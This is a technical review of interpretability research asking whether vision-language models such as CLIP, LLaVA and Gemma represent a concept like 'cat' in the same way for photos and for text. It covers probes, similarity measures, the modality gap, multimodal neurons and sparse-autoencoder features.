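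The place where a probe works best may also be a place where the information no longer matters. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained probes on the image positions of LLaVA-NeXT and could read which of 1,000 kinds of object a photo showed throughout the network. But setting all the activations at those positions to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on how coherent the model's descriptions were. By then, the model had apparently passed on what it needed to the text positions. (Coherence is a limited measure, since a fluent description of the wrong animal would also score well.)

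Similarly, when Wang and colleagues added a direction for joy to their model's activations at layer 27, where the probes transferred best, the model's writing became no more joyful than when they added a random direction. Adding the joy direction at four earlier layers together had an effect about 26 times as large, partly because it used four layers instead of one. At layer 18 alone, the effect was about 7 times as large as at layer 27, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

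A probe can also do poorly on a task even though the model uses the probe's direction for that task. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that was trained to tell left from right and was only 60% accurate at telling above from below. Yet strengthening the probe's direction inside the model corrected a third of the model's mistakes about above and below. A text probe that does poorly on photos of cats could likewise have found a direction that the model uses for cats in both text and photos.

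## Do a photo of a cat and the word "cat" get similar representations?

Researchers can also look for a shared concept without training a probe. They run a cat photo and the word "cat" through the model and measure how similar the activations are at each layer. Two common measures of similarity can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations.

Cosine similarity, which dual encoders use to match photos with labels, compares the photo's vector with the word's vector. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Nearest-neighbour overlap compares photos only with other photos, and words only with other words. For the cat, a researcher lists the k things whose photos are closest to the cat photo and the k things whose names are closest to "cat", and calculates

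overlap = number of things on both lists / k.

Averaging this over cats, dogs and everything else in the test gives the overlap for the layer.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The table shows their values for photos of four things, and two ways the layer might represent the names of those things.

| Thing | Photo | Word in the split layer | Word in the spelling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
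| Cat | (10, 2) | (−10, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Hen | (10, 1) | (−10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| Cap | (10, −1) | (−10, −1) | (10, 1) |
| Pen | (10, −2) | (−10, −2) | (10, −2) |

In the split layer, photos and their matching words have an average cosine of −0.95, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But among both the photos and the words, the cat's nearest neighbour is the hen and the cap's is the pen. With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour overlap is 100%.

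In the spelling layer, the average cosine is 0.99, but the overlap is zero. The cat photo is next to the hen photo, whereas the word "cat" is next to "cap" and "hen" is next to "pen". The cosine is high only because the first number in every representation is 10. Even the cat photo and the word "pen" have a cosine of 0.92.

Subtracting each modality's average, as with the probes, removes the first number. The average cosine then becomes 1 in the split layer and 0 in the spelling layer, which agrees with the overlap. Researchers can also subtract a baseline, the average cosine between photos and words that don't match. Without one of these corrections, even a cosine of 0.9 is little evidence that a photo and a word have similar representations because they share a concept.

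A weakness of overlap is that it ignores which directions the activations use, so the rotated toy layer described earlier would get a perfect score.

### Two clouds with a gap between them

The split layer is an extreme case of the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this gap in CLIP with 5,000 photos and their captions. CLIP scales every vector to a length of 1, so the vectors all lie on a sphere. The researchers averaged the photo vectors xᵢ and the caption vectors yᵢ, and took the distance between the two centres:

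gap = | (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ |

It came to 0.82. For comparison, two vectors of length 1 at right angles are about 1.41 apart.

Part of the gap exists before any training. In an untrained network, activations for different inputs tend to point in nearly the same direction, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. In one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between the activations for two inputs was 0.99. They also gave the same data to 25 copies of a network, each with different random weights, and each copy produced a different narrow cone. The outputs of CLIP's image and text encoders therefore start in different regions, and would do so even if both encoders processed photos.

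Training doesn't have to bring them together. For photo i, CLIP's training lowers

loss = − log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum covers all the captions in the batch, and τ, the temperature, sets how heavily the loss penalises near misses. Suppose we add the same vector c to every caption. Each product xᵢ · yⱼ grows by xᵢ · c, so the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor and the loss stays the same (ignoring the rescaling to length 1). The photo still has the same best caption. This is how CLIP can label a cat photo correctly although every caption, including the right one, is some distance away. A second half of the loss chooses a photo for each caption, and a constant gap can be harmless there too, provided that all photos have the same component along c.

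Moving the photo and caption embeddings closer together raised the loss at CLIP's own temperature. To separate the effects of training and starting position, Liang and colleagues trained two small versions of CLIP from scratch. In one, the gap between photos and captions grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the caption embeddings onto the photo embeddings, so the gap began at 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

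Other researchers emphasise different causes. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap appeared even in a simulation without the factors that earlier work had blamed, and attributes it to contrastive training, the comparison of right and wrong pairs in the formula above. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews further proposals, including too little training and captions that contain less information than their photos. None of these explanations attributes the gap to a difference in how CLIP arranges photos of animals and words for animals. The size of the gap depends only on the centres of the two clouds, so the layouts inside them could be identical or completely different.

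Changing the gap after training has small and inconsistent effects. When Liang and colleagues shifted and rescaled the vectors, widening the gap raised accuracy on ten everyday categories from 90.1% to 90.8%, while narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%.

We can learn little about cats from the separate clusters in the plot of Gato's activations mentioned earlier. Each point averages 128 tokens, so if 10 of them were patches showing a cat, anything specific to the cat would shrink to 10/128 of its size, or about 8%. The points are coloured by task, so we can't tell which ones involved a cat. The separate clusters might also have had the same internal layout, as in the split layer. A more useful plot would show the activations for cat patches and for the word "cat" separately, and likewise for other animals, with each modality's average subtracted and the points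 coloured by animal.

### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models bring different kinds of input into one shared space in their middle layers, process them there, and convert the result into the required form near the output. It also proposes that a model's main training language, usually English, gives the space much of its structure. The name comes from a theory about the human brain.

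Their basic test uses a baseline. If s is the cosine between two activations at the same layer, the hypothesis predicts

s(cat photo, its caption) > s(cat photo, unrelated caption).

In a test on 1,000 captioned photos, the vision-language models LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B both gave a photo and its caption more similar representations than a photo and a non-matching caption. Both models learned only to predict what comes next in a sequence, so this similarity arose without the explicit reward that CLIP's training gives it.

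However, the baseline was easy to beat. A random caption differs from the right one in almost everything, so the similarity could come from something else in the scene, such as a sofa, as with the probes. A version of the test for cats would compare the photo with a caption in which only the animal had changed.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in several other kinds of input:

- Translations: in four language models, English and Chinese versions of a sentence were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.
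- Sums: "5+3" was similar to "five plus three", and to a lesser extent to "two plus six", which has the same value but different numbers.
- Sentence structure: a sentence was closer to a formal description of its meaning than to one with two people's names swapped. Since both descriptions contained the same words, shared vocabulary can't explain the difference. BLOOM, the weakest of the models, did little better than chance.
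- Sounds: recordings such as a duck quacking were closer to their own labels than to other labels.

The logit lens gives a rough reading of what the shared space contains. It applies the formula that scores each word at the last layer, u · h, to the activations of an earlier layer, and the highest-scoring word roughly indicates what those activations represent. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end. When Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, processed English text, the Chinese translation scored higher than the English word. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear internal language, but translations still had similar activations.

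For images, the researchers gave LLaVA pictures that were entirely red, green, blue or black. At the best layers, the colour's name was the highest-scoring word at an image position a little over 20% of the time. That is impressive given that the lens scores the whole vocabulary, but another word still came first in most cases.

#### Changing a picture with a word

Similar activations could be a by-product of training that the model never uses. To test this, Wu and colleagues put vectors associated with English words into the model while it processed another kind of input, and checked whether the output changed as expected.

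| Input | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | Add the difference between "Good" and "Bad" | The tone shifted about as well as with words in the text's own language |
| "4=1+" | Push "three" towards "two" | The model wrote "2+1" instead of "3" in over 90% of cases at best |
| A Python function call | Add the difference between "start" and "end" | The model added a starting value in up to 67% of cases |
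| A picture with two colours | Replace one colour with the word for a third | The model named the new colour and the untouched one in over 80% of cases at best |
| An animal sound | Push the animal's name towards another animal's | The answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted accordingly |

In the sums, the model wrote 2 instead of 3 and then added the missing 1 to make the sum correct, so it did more than repeat the word the researchers had inserted.

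The colour experiment comes closest to the case of a cat photo. Inserting the vector for the word "red" might make Chameleon more likely to say "red" whatever the picture showed, so the researchers showed it two colours and replaced only one. An answer counted only if it also named the other colour correctly. The high success rate shows that later layers can use a vector taken from a word as if it had come from part of a picture.

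The intervention doesn't show that a photo normally produces the inserted vector, because the colour readings came from LLaVA and the intervention was in Chameleon. The vector also came from the output step, where Chameleon uses it to produce the word "red", and reading "red" in a typed question might lead to a different state. Colour is also about the simplest visual property. Even without intervention, Chameleon couldn't reliably recognise colours beyond the four in the test, or name a flag containing the two colours shown.

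### At which layer do they meet?

Wu and colleagues report that image and text representations become similar in the middle layers. Later studies have put this point as early as the first layer and as late as the last few.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a model to study this question by joining CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model. They trained only a linear adapter between the two and kept the language model's weights fixed, so training couldn't change how it processed the word "cat". The adapter had to turn photos into input the language model could already process.

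Venhoff and colleagues then examined the activations at the image positions with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, in this case one learned from text alone. At each layer, they measured how accurately the dictionary could reproduce the image's activations and how many features this took. They also asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three strongest features matched something in the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26, which the researchers take as the point where the image representations are fully aligned with the language model's own features.

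*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* reaches a very different conclusion about a related model, Gemma 3 4B. The researchers ran the generated-image test described earlier on more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. GPT-5 judged the images, and in those generated for layer 1 it recognised about half of the animals and over 70% of the seasons.

These figures depend on a hint, because GPT-5 was told the category in questions such as "What animal is in the image?" For seasons, guessing would be right a quarter of the time, since there are only four. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some of the images also contained writing that described the concept instead of a picture of it, like the painted sign in the cat example, and the researchers didn't count how many.

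A second test in the same paper used ordinary photos instead of generated images. The researchers compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photos of each fruit and 100 images of random noise, after subtracting a baseline from both words and images. Each word was more similar to photos of its own fruit than to photos of the other from the first layer to about the fifteenth, and again from about layer 22 onwards.

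In the layers between, both words were more similar to random noise than to any of the fruit photos, and the generated images also stopped being recognisable. This did not happen in a different model, InternVL 3 8B. So even with a baseline subtracted, cosine similarity can give an absurd ranking at some layers of one model and a sensible one at the same depth in another.

#### Comparing across layers

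In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to earlier methods comparing image activations with the wrong vectors. The logit lens uses the model's output word vectors, which suit the last layers. Another common method uses the input word vectors, which don't yet reflect any context. LatentLens instead compares each image patch with words the model has read in a sentence, using activations from eight layers.

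The researchers collected these activations from nearly 3 million captions. For each patch, they found the five most similar words in context and asked GPT-5 whether any of them fitted the picture. Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers they tested, at least one word fitted for 68% of patches. The figure was 24% for the logit lens and 32% for the vectors of incoming words. (The test was fairly generous, since a word could also count if it was only conceptually related to the patch or described something elsewhere in the image.)

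Krojer and colleagues also recorded which layer the best matches came from. Image vectors that had just entered the language model were often most similar to word vectors from layers 8 to 16, rather than to those from the same early stage. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap.

Two studies can measure the same activations correctly and still disagree about where a photo and a word match, because they compare different layers. Suppose a cat photo produces the activation (0, 2) at every layer. The word "cat" produces (2, 0) at the first layer, where the activation encodes little more than its spelling, and (0, 2) by layer 8. A researcher who compares the two at the same layer would find a cosine of 0 at the first layer and 1 at layer 8, and conclude that the representations converge in the middle layers. A researcher who compares the photo at each layer with the word at every layer would find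 a cosine of 1 from the first layer of the photo onward.

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly this pattern in PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. When words entered the model, their nearest neighbours were mostly variants of the same word rather than synonyms, whereas image patches already had meaningful neighbours. Over the first ten layers, image activations changed little from one layer to the next, while text activations changed a lot. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, connected text mostly with text until the last few layers.

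The neighbours of the image patches were other image patches, though. This suggests that the image encoder had organised the photo by content, as it is meant to, before the language model received it, but doesn't show that the patches resembled words. The study also used only 100 to 200 samples for most of its tests, and the researchers chose the example patches by hand.

They also copied image activations from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and found that the output barely changed. Doing the same with text changed it drastically. They conclude that the model hardly transforms images between those layers. But the result would be the same if the last layers no longer needed the image positions, as Rajaram and colleagues found for the later layers of another model. Replacing the late activations with those of an unrelated photo would help distinguish these explanations.

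| Study | What it compares | Where images and text meet |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Image activations with features learned from text, at the same layer | Around layer 18 of 26 |
| *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* | Images with words, at the same layer | Layer 1 of 34, for some concepts |
| Krojer and colleagues | Image patches with words in context, from several layers | On entry, but with words from the middle layers |
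| Shanbhag and colleagues | Attention between image and text positions | Mainly in the last few of 18 layers |

The studies also set very different standards. The word "apple" needs only a slight similarity to apple photos to match them better than it matches orange photos. Reproducing an image's activations from a dictionary of text features is harder, because nearly everything in those activations has to resemble text. A model could therefore pass the easier test at layer 1 and the harder one at layer 18. Studies of attention measure when information moves between positions, which may happen later than when the two positions first hold similar information.

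Krojer and colleagues found large differences between models even when they applied the same three methods to all of them, so method doesn't explain all the differences. When they compared image patches with the vectors of incoming words, between 34 and 62% of patches had a fitting word in models built on the language model OLMo, but fewer than 20% did in those built on Qwen2. Training may also matter. Gemma 3's language model learned from images and text together, so its early layers could adapt, whereas those of the language model in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment could not.

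Whether a model has a shared concept usually depends on whether the photo and the word match at the same layer. Each layer has its own weights, so a photo whose representation enters the model resembling a word's at layer 8 still goes through layers 1 to 7 first. If those layers retrieve facts about cats using the word's early form, they may not retrieve them for the photo, as in the earlier explanation of late recognition. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the matches they found affect what a model does.

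### Networks trained apart also align

A stronger reason for caution comes from networks that have no connection to each other. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, compared image networks with language models trained separately on text. The two had different weights, different training data and activations of different lengths, so a direct cosine was impossible. Instead, the researchers gave 1,000 photos to one network and their captions to the other, and tried to predict one set of activations from the other with a linear formula. If X holds the activations for the photos and Y those for the captions, they looked for the weights W that minimise

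|XW − Y|² + λ|W|²

where λ discourages large weights that would fit only the examples at hand. They then tested the prediction on photos and captions that they hadn't used to find W, and measured its correlation with the real activations.

Prediction was poor in the earliest layers of both networks and best in the middle to late ones, much like several of the results for vision-language models. It worked in both directions and seemed to depend on content. Turning the photos grey or rotating them by 15 degrees made no notable difference. Removing the background lowered the score, and removing the objects while keeping the background lowered it further. Shuffling the words of a caption hurt the prediction of captions from photos, but not of photos from captions.

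Averaging the activations for several captions of the same photo improved the match, perhaps because quirks of wording cancelled out. Averaging brought no benefit when the researchers paired photos with the wrong captions, so averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement. The main results also held with a second measure of alignment and a second collection of photos.

The usual explanation is that photos and text describe the same world. Cats and dogs look alike and also appear in similar sentences, so a network trained on either photos or text would tend to represent them similarly. A paper by He and colleagues traces this idea to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues named in 2024 after finding that more capable language models align more closely with larger image models.

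Two unconnected networks can arrange their representations in much the same way, even though they can't share an internal state. So if a photo of a cat and the word "cat" have similar neighbours inside a single model, the model could equally have two separate representations of the same world, each learned from its own data. Nearest-neighbour overlap and linear prediction can't rule this out.

Wu and colleagues point out that their evidence is of a different kind, because they compared activations within one model without any conversion. Their comparison rules out the possibility that images and text have similar layouts that are rotated relative to each other. It doesn't establish that the model uses one state for both, since CLIP's two encoders also produce directly comparable vectors without sharing any state.

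Similarity does make sharing easier to build. In earlier work described by He and colleagues, researchers connected a frozen image network to a frozen language model by training one linear adapter, and the combined system could caption photos. Neither network changed, so the alignment between their activations stayed the same, but a cat photo could now affect the language model's words through the adapter, which was impossible without it.

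## Are there single neurons or features for cat?

With probes and similarity measures, researchers decide in advance what to look for. They can also start from a single part of the network, record which inputs activate it most, and see what those inputs have in common. A good candidate for a shared concept of cat would respond to cats in both photos and text, and to little else. The simplest part to examine is a single unit, or neuron.

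### The Spider-Man neuron

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons in CLIP that each seemed to represent a single concept. The best example, neuron 244 in a mid-sized version of CLIP, responds to photos of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the word "spider". The researchers compared such neurons to cells in the human brain that respond to a particular person's photo, drawing and written name.

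But the word "spider" reached neuron 244 as a picture. Goh and colleagues studied only the half of CLIP that processes images, and by "text" they mean writing that is visible in an image. The typed word goes through CLIP's other half, which has its own neurons, so it can't activate neuron 244 at all. The neuron therefore connects two kinds of picture, not a picture and a text input. (The researchers considered the agreement between CLIP's two halves less interesting, because training directly rewards it.)

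Matching shapes can't explain why neuron 244 responds to both spiders and images of the word "spider", since the two look nothing alike. A similar neuron for cats would respond to both the animal and a sign with the word "cat" painted on it. A shared concept also requires a response to the word as typed text.

These neurons also respond to things related to the concepts they are named after. A neuron for the colour yellow also responds to images of the words "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump, but it also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. They think of such neurons as representing topics. A cat neuron of this kind might respond strongly to cats and weakly to kittens' toys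 and vets.

Not everything that CLIP recognises has its own neuron. Most people it can identify are represented by a combination of neurons. OpenAI's researchers reported that CLIP could often identify photos taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction in the model's activations or in some more complicated pattern. So a model may represent cats well even if nobody can find a cat neuron in it.

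### An apple labelled "iPod"

Because CLIP's image half responds to writing, a handwritten label can make it misidentify an object. When the researchers taped a label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, and according to Gizmodo it was more confident in this answer than in the correct one without the label. When "iPod" was written eight times across a photo of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Adding dollar signs to an image of a dog made CLIP identify it as a piggy bank, and the researchers had already found a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

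A neuron that responds to both an object and its written name would explain these mistakes. If the later steps use only that neuron, they cannot distinguish an image containing the object from one containing its name.

However, separate units could lead to the same mistakes. If toy network B received a photo of a dog with "cat" written on it, its separate unit for the word could push the score for "cat" above the score for "dog". So the mistakes show that the object and its written name affect the same answer, but not that they do so through the same neuron. The piggy bank example is somewhat better evidence, because the team knew of a finance neuron that both piggy banks and dollar signs activate. But the dollar signs could also have affected other neurons. To check, one could hold the finance neuron at its usual value and see whether CLIP recognised the dog again.

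CLIP also keeps some information about the writing itself. Goh and colleagues found a few neurons that respond to strings of letters, including one for "-ing", in the same late layer as the neurons for topics.

### Why researchers moved on from neurons

The team examined a seemingly random sample of 50 neurons from the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. They could interpret 76% of them. Another 18% were polysemantic (they responded to several unrelated things), and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%. That is a good result for single neurons, but the sample is small, so the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

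A network can end up with mixed neurons because it has more things to represent than it has neurons. Here is a toy layer that represents four things with two neurons:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Spoon | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to cats and cars, and neuron 2 responds equally to cats and spoons, so neither is a cat neuron. But the average of the two is positive only for cats. This layer therefore has a cat feature, which is a direction that combines both neurons.

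In a real layer nobody knows the useful directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder, mentioned earlier as a tool for rewriting activations in terms of features, is a small extra network that learns them. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run many inputs through the model and record the activations x at one layer.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, z, one for each feature in the dictionary:

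   z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

   Here W₁ and b₁ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

   x̂ = W₂z + b₂

   Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is.
4. Training adjusts all these weights to lower

   loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

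The first term of the autoencoder's training loss penalises a poor copy of the input, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features for each input. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each feature most and give it a name such as "cat".

Some versions replace the penalty in step 4 with a fixed limit, keeping only the k most active features for each input and setting the rest to 0.

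In the toy layer, an autoencoder could learn four features, one for each thing. For the cat, the encoder gives 1 for the cat feature and 0 for the others, and the decoder rebuilds (1, 1) exactly. A cat next to a car gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which the encoder correctly separates into one cat and one car. But a cat in a tree gives (0, 0), so the encoder detects neither. A network can therefore represent many features with few neurons only if most of the features are absent most of the time, which is why the autoencoder is trained to describe each input with few active features.

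*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared features with neurons in the image network DINOv2. It looked for those that responded to nearly every member of a category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to nothing outside it. None of the network's 61,440 neurons did this, and only 479 of the 491,520 features did (about 0.1%). The larger number of features doesn't explain the difference, because only 6 of 491,520 random directions met the same standard.

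The features in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders on the same activations from SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP, changing only the random starting weights. Each had 4,096 features. After the researchers matched the features of different autoencoders as closely as possible, the average similarity was only 0.16. But about 512 features accounted for 99% of the total activation, and among those the similarity was 0.92. The features that varied between autoencoders were mostly for rare things, such as yaks, so a feature for something as common as a cat is more likely to reappear in another autoencoder.

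### Eyes, dogs and cats in text

A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes features that respond to the same thing in ASCII art, SVG code and ordinary prose. ASCII art builds pictures out of typed characters, and SVG code describes a drawing as a series of shapes, such as a black circle with a given position and radius. The researchers removed all comments and descriptions from the drawings, so nothing in the code identified the parts of the face.

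One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 responded to the eyes of an ASCII face, to the circles that formed the eyes of an SVG face, and to prose about eyes in several languages. Other features responded to mouths, ears and whole animals, including dogs and cats. Autoencoders trained on a middle layer revealed features of this kind in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Whether these features activated depended on context. The eye feature did not respond to an @ sign on its own, but it did respond to one below a few characters that outlined the top of a head. In a dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code. When they moved the curves of another dog's mouth away from its eyes, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. The features therefore seem to respond to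 what a shape probably depicts, given what came before it, rather than to particular strings of characters.

Unlike the Spider-Man neuron, the eye feature responds to ordinary text about eyes as well as to depictions of them. But every input was text, since ASCII art and SVG code reach Claude through the same vocabulary as prose. The note doesn't test whether a photo of a cat activates the feature that responds to a cat in code. Anthropic also asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

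The note separates features that respond when the input depicts something from "motor" features, which respond when the model is about to write a particular word. One motor feature is a "say cat" feature, and strengthening it while Claude drew a smiley face added ears and whiskers. A "say cat" feature could become active both when a model is about to name the cat in a photo and when it is about to write "cat" in a conversation. That would show only that the two tasks share a step in producing the word.

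### Defining a clock and describing one

Olson and colleagues used photos in a small experiment on LLaVA 1.5. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a middle layer while the model captioned images. They then asked the model to define an object, with questions such as "What is a clock?", and recorded which of the autoencoder's features were active. Next they showed it a photo of a clock, asked for a description that didn't name it, and recorded the active features again. For nearly every kind of object they examined, the most active 1% of features overlapped between the definition and the description.

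This is close to the question about cats because it compares text-only dialogue with captioning in a single model. The researchers caution that the overlap is a qualitative observation that needs further validation.

The overlap could also come from similar wording, because the researchers took the features for the photo from LLaVA's response and not from the image itself. A definition of a clock and a description of one are both English text, and both are likely to mention hands, numbers and time. Features for those words could overlap even if LLaVA recognised the clock in a way unrelated to how it processes the word "clock". Researchers could help test this by comparing the definition of a clock with descriptions of other objects, and by recording features at the image positions before LLaVA writes anything.

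### Features that respond to only one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for shared features in four models, including CLIP and SigLIP2, using 600,000 embeddings of photos and captions. (An embedding is the vector a model produces for a whole photo or text.) For each feature they calculated

modality score = average activation for images / (average activation for images + average activation for text).

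A feature that responds only to images scores 1, one that responds only to text scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and the few features that contributed most scored even closer. If we take these scores at face value, the models have one feature for cats in photos and another for cats in captions.

Yet the directions of many of these features depended little on whether an input was a photo or a caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the limit on how many features can be active makes them look more specific to images or text than they are. In a toy example, an embedding has three numbers, for "this is an image", "this is text" and "cat", so a cat photo is (1, 0, 1) and its caption is (0, 1, 1). The autoencoder has two cat features, one pointing along (0.2, 0, 1) and the other along (0, 0.2, 1).

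| | First cat feature | Second cat feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cat photo, before the limit | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Caption, before the limit | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Cat photo, after the limit | 1.2 | 0 |
| Caption, after the limit | 0 | 1.2 |

If the limit allows only the stronger of the two features to activate, the first responds only to photos and the second only to captions, which gives them modality scores of 1 and 0. But their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so they are nearly the same feature.

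To find such pairs, the researchers introduced the Bridge Score. For feature i in a photo and feature j in its caption, it is

bridge(i, j) = average(zᵢ × zⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the activations of the two features, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions. The score is high only if the features tend to be active for matching photos and captions and also point in similar directions. In the toy example it is 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.96, or about 1.4. The researchers found many pairs of this kind, often with several related features on each side.

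So a modality score near 0 or 1 isn't good evidence of separate concepts. A high Bridge Score isn't good evidence of a single shared concept either, at least in models like CLIP. Training rewards those models for giving a photo and its caption similar vectors, so we should expect some pairs of features to have high scores.

### Can a method that rewards sharing be evidence of it?

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that ordinary autoencoders miss features that really are shared. (Fel also worked on the Bridge Score.) Their argument rests on an assumption they call Iso-Energy, or equal energy: if feature k represents a shared concept, then

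average of zₖ² over images = average of zₖ² over texts.

One study trained an autoencoder with a small added reward for activating the same features on a photo and its caption. In six CLIP-like models, most of the resulting features responded to both images and text. A few strong ones responded to only one, and the researchers think these mainly mark whether an input is an image or text.

The assumption is doubtful for some concepts. Suppose a sofa appears in 30% of photos but only 10% of captions mention one. A sofa feature that is equally strong whenever it is active will then have three times as much energy for images, so it would break the rule even though the photos and captions share it.

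Finding more shared features after rewarding them proves little by itself, because the reward may have produced features that don't fit the data. Such features should make the new dictionary less accurate than the old one at reproducing the activations. The new dictionary did about as well, with the share of variation reproduced falling from 85.9% to 83.7% in one version of CLIP and by at most 1.2 percentage points in the other models.

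But two dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well. In the toy example, one dictionary describes the cat photo, (1, 0, 1), as the first cat feature plus 0.8 of an "image" feature, and the caption as the second cat feature plus 0.8 of a "text" feature. The other describes both with a single cat feature, (0, 0, 1), plus 1.0 of the "image" or "text" feature. Both dictionaries use two features per input and reproduce the activations exactly. The reward makes the autoencoder learn the second dictionary, even though the first fits the activations just as well.

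Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore tried their method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. When the data contained features that were identical in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder recovered them poorly. The new one did considerably better, although its accuracy in recovering when each feature was active was only 0.52. When corresponding features pointed in different directions, the two methods did equally well, so the reward hadn't created shared features where there were none. These results are the best reason to trust the method, but their weight depends on how closely the artificial data resembles real embeddings.

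The researchers also removed all the one-sided features from the real embeddings and tested whether the models could still match photos to their captions. Five of the six models lost a negligible amount, at most 0.021 on the researchers' measure, and the gap between images and text nearly disappeared. The sixth, the smaller of two CLIP models, lost 0.125. The researchers conclude that matching photos to captions depends on the shared features.

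This result is less surprising than it sounds, because any part of a photo's vector that is at right angles to every caption's vector adds nothing to the product these models use for matching. Matching must therefore depend on directions that both photos and captions use. Removing the one-sided features found by the ordinary autoencoder also lowered performance by at most 0.039 in the same five models. Ordinary features may therefore have been less misleading about these models than Dhimoïla and colleagues suggest, at least for matching captions to photos.

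A method that rewards sharing can show that a shared description is possible and accurate, which wouldn't be true of every network, but not that the network has one cat feature rather than two nearly identical ones. The difference may not matter much, because a later layer that used the direction (0, 0, 1) would detect the cat either way. But the six models have no later layers that both modalities pass through, and the researchers leave open whether their findings extend to models that generate text.

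### Comparing 21 encoders

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, avoided the problem by training a separate autoencoder for each network, with no reward for sharing. They then gave photos to the image encoders and the matching captions to the text encoders, and compared how the features rose and fell. For feature i of network A, they found the feature of network B whose activations had the highest correlation with it, ρᵢ. The overall score is the average

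score(A → B) = Σ Sᵢ ρᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the total activation of feature i, so that features count for more if they are active often or strongly. The score can differ in the two directions, because B may have a match for most of A's features while also having many that A lacks.

The study covered 21 encoders. These are some of the results for the larger versions on COCO, the collection of everyday photos used to test GPV-1:

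| Features of | Matched with features of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image encoder | DINOv2, trained only on images | 0.486 |
| CLIP's image encoder | CLIP's text encoder | 0.209 |
| CLIP's text encoder | CLIP's image encoder | 0.253 |
| SigLIP2's image encoder | SigLIP2's text encoder | 0.171 |
| SigLIP2's text encoder | SigLIP2's image encoder | 0.050 |
| DINOv2 | BERT, trained only on text | 0.233 |
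| BERT | DINOv2 | 0.177 |

CLIP's image encoder was much more similar to another image network than to its own text encoder. SigLIP2's image and text encoders matched each other less well than DINOv2 and BERT did, even though DINOv2 and BERT were trained separately. This fits the earlier finding that separately trained networks can align.

The score across modalities is low partly because of the data. A caption mentions only some of what a photo shows, so even identical features would not always be active together. With the same networks, the average score between image and text encoders in the last layers was about 0.2 on COCO, where people wrote captions for each photo, and about 0.12 on a collection of web captions. The second score may be lower because the web captions fit their photos less well.

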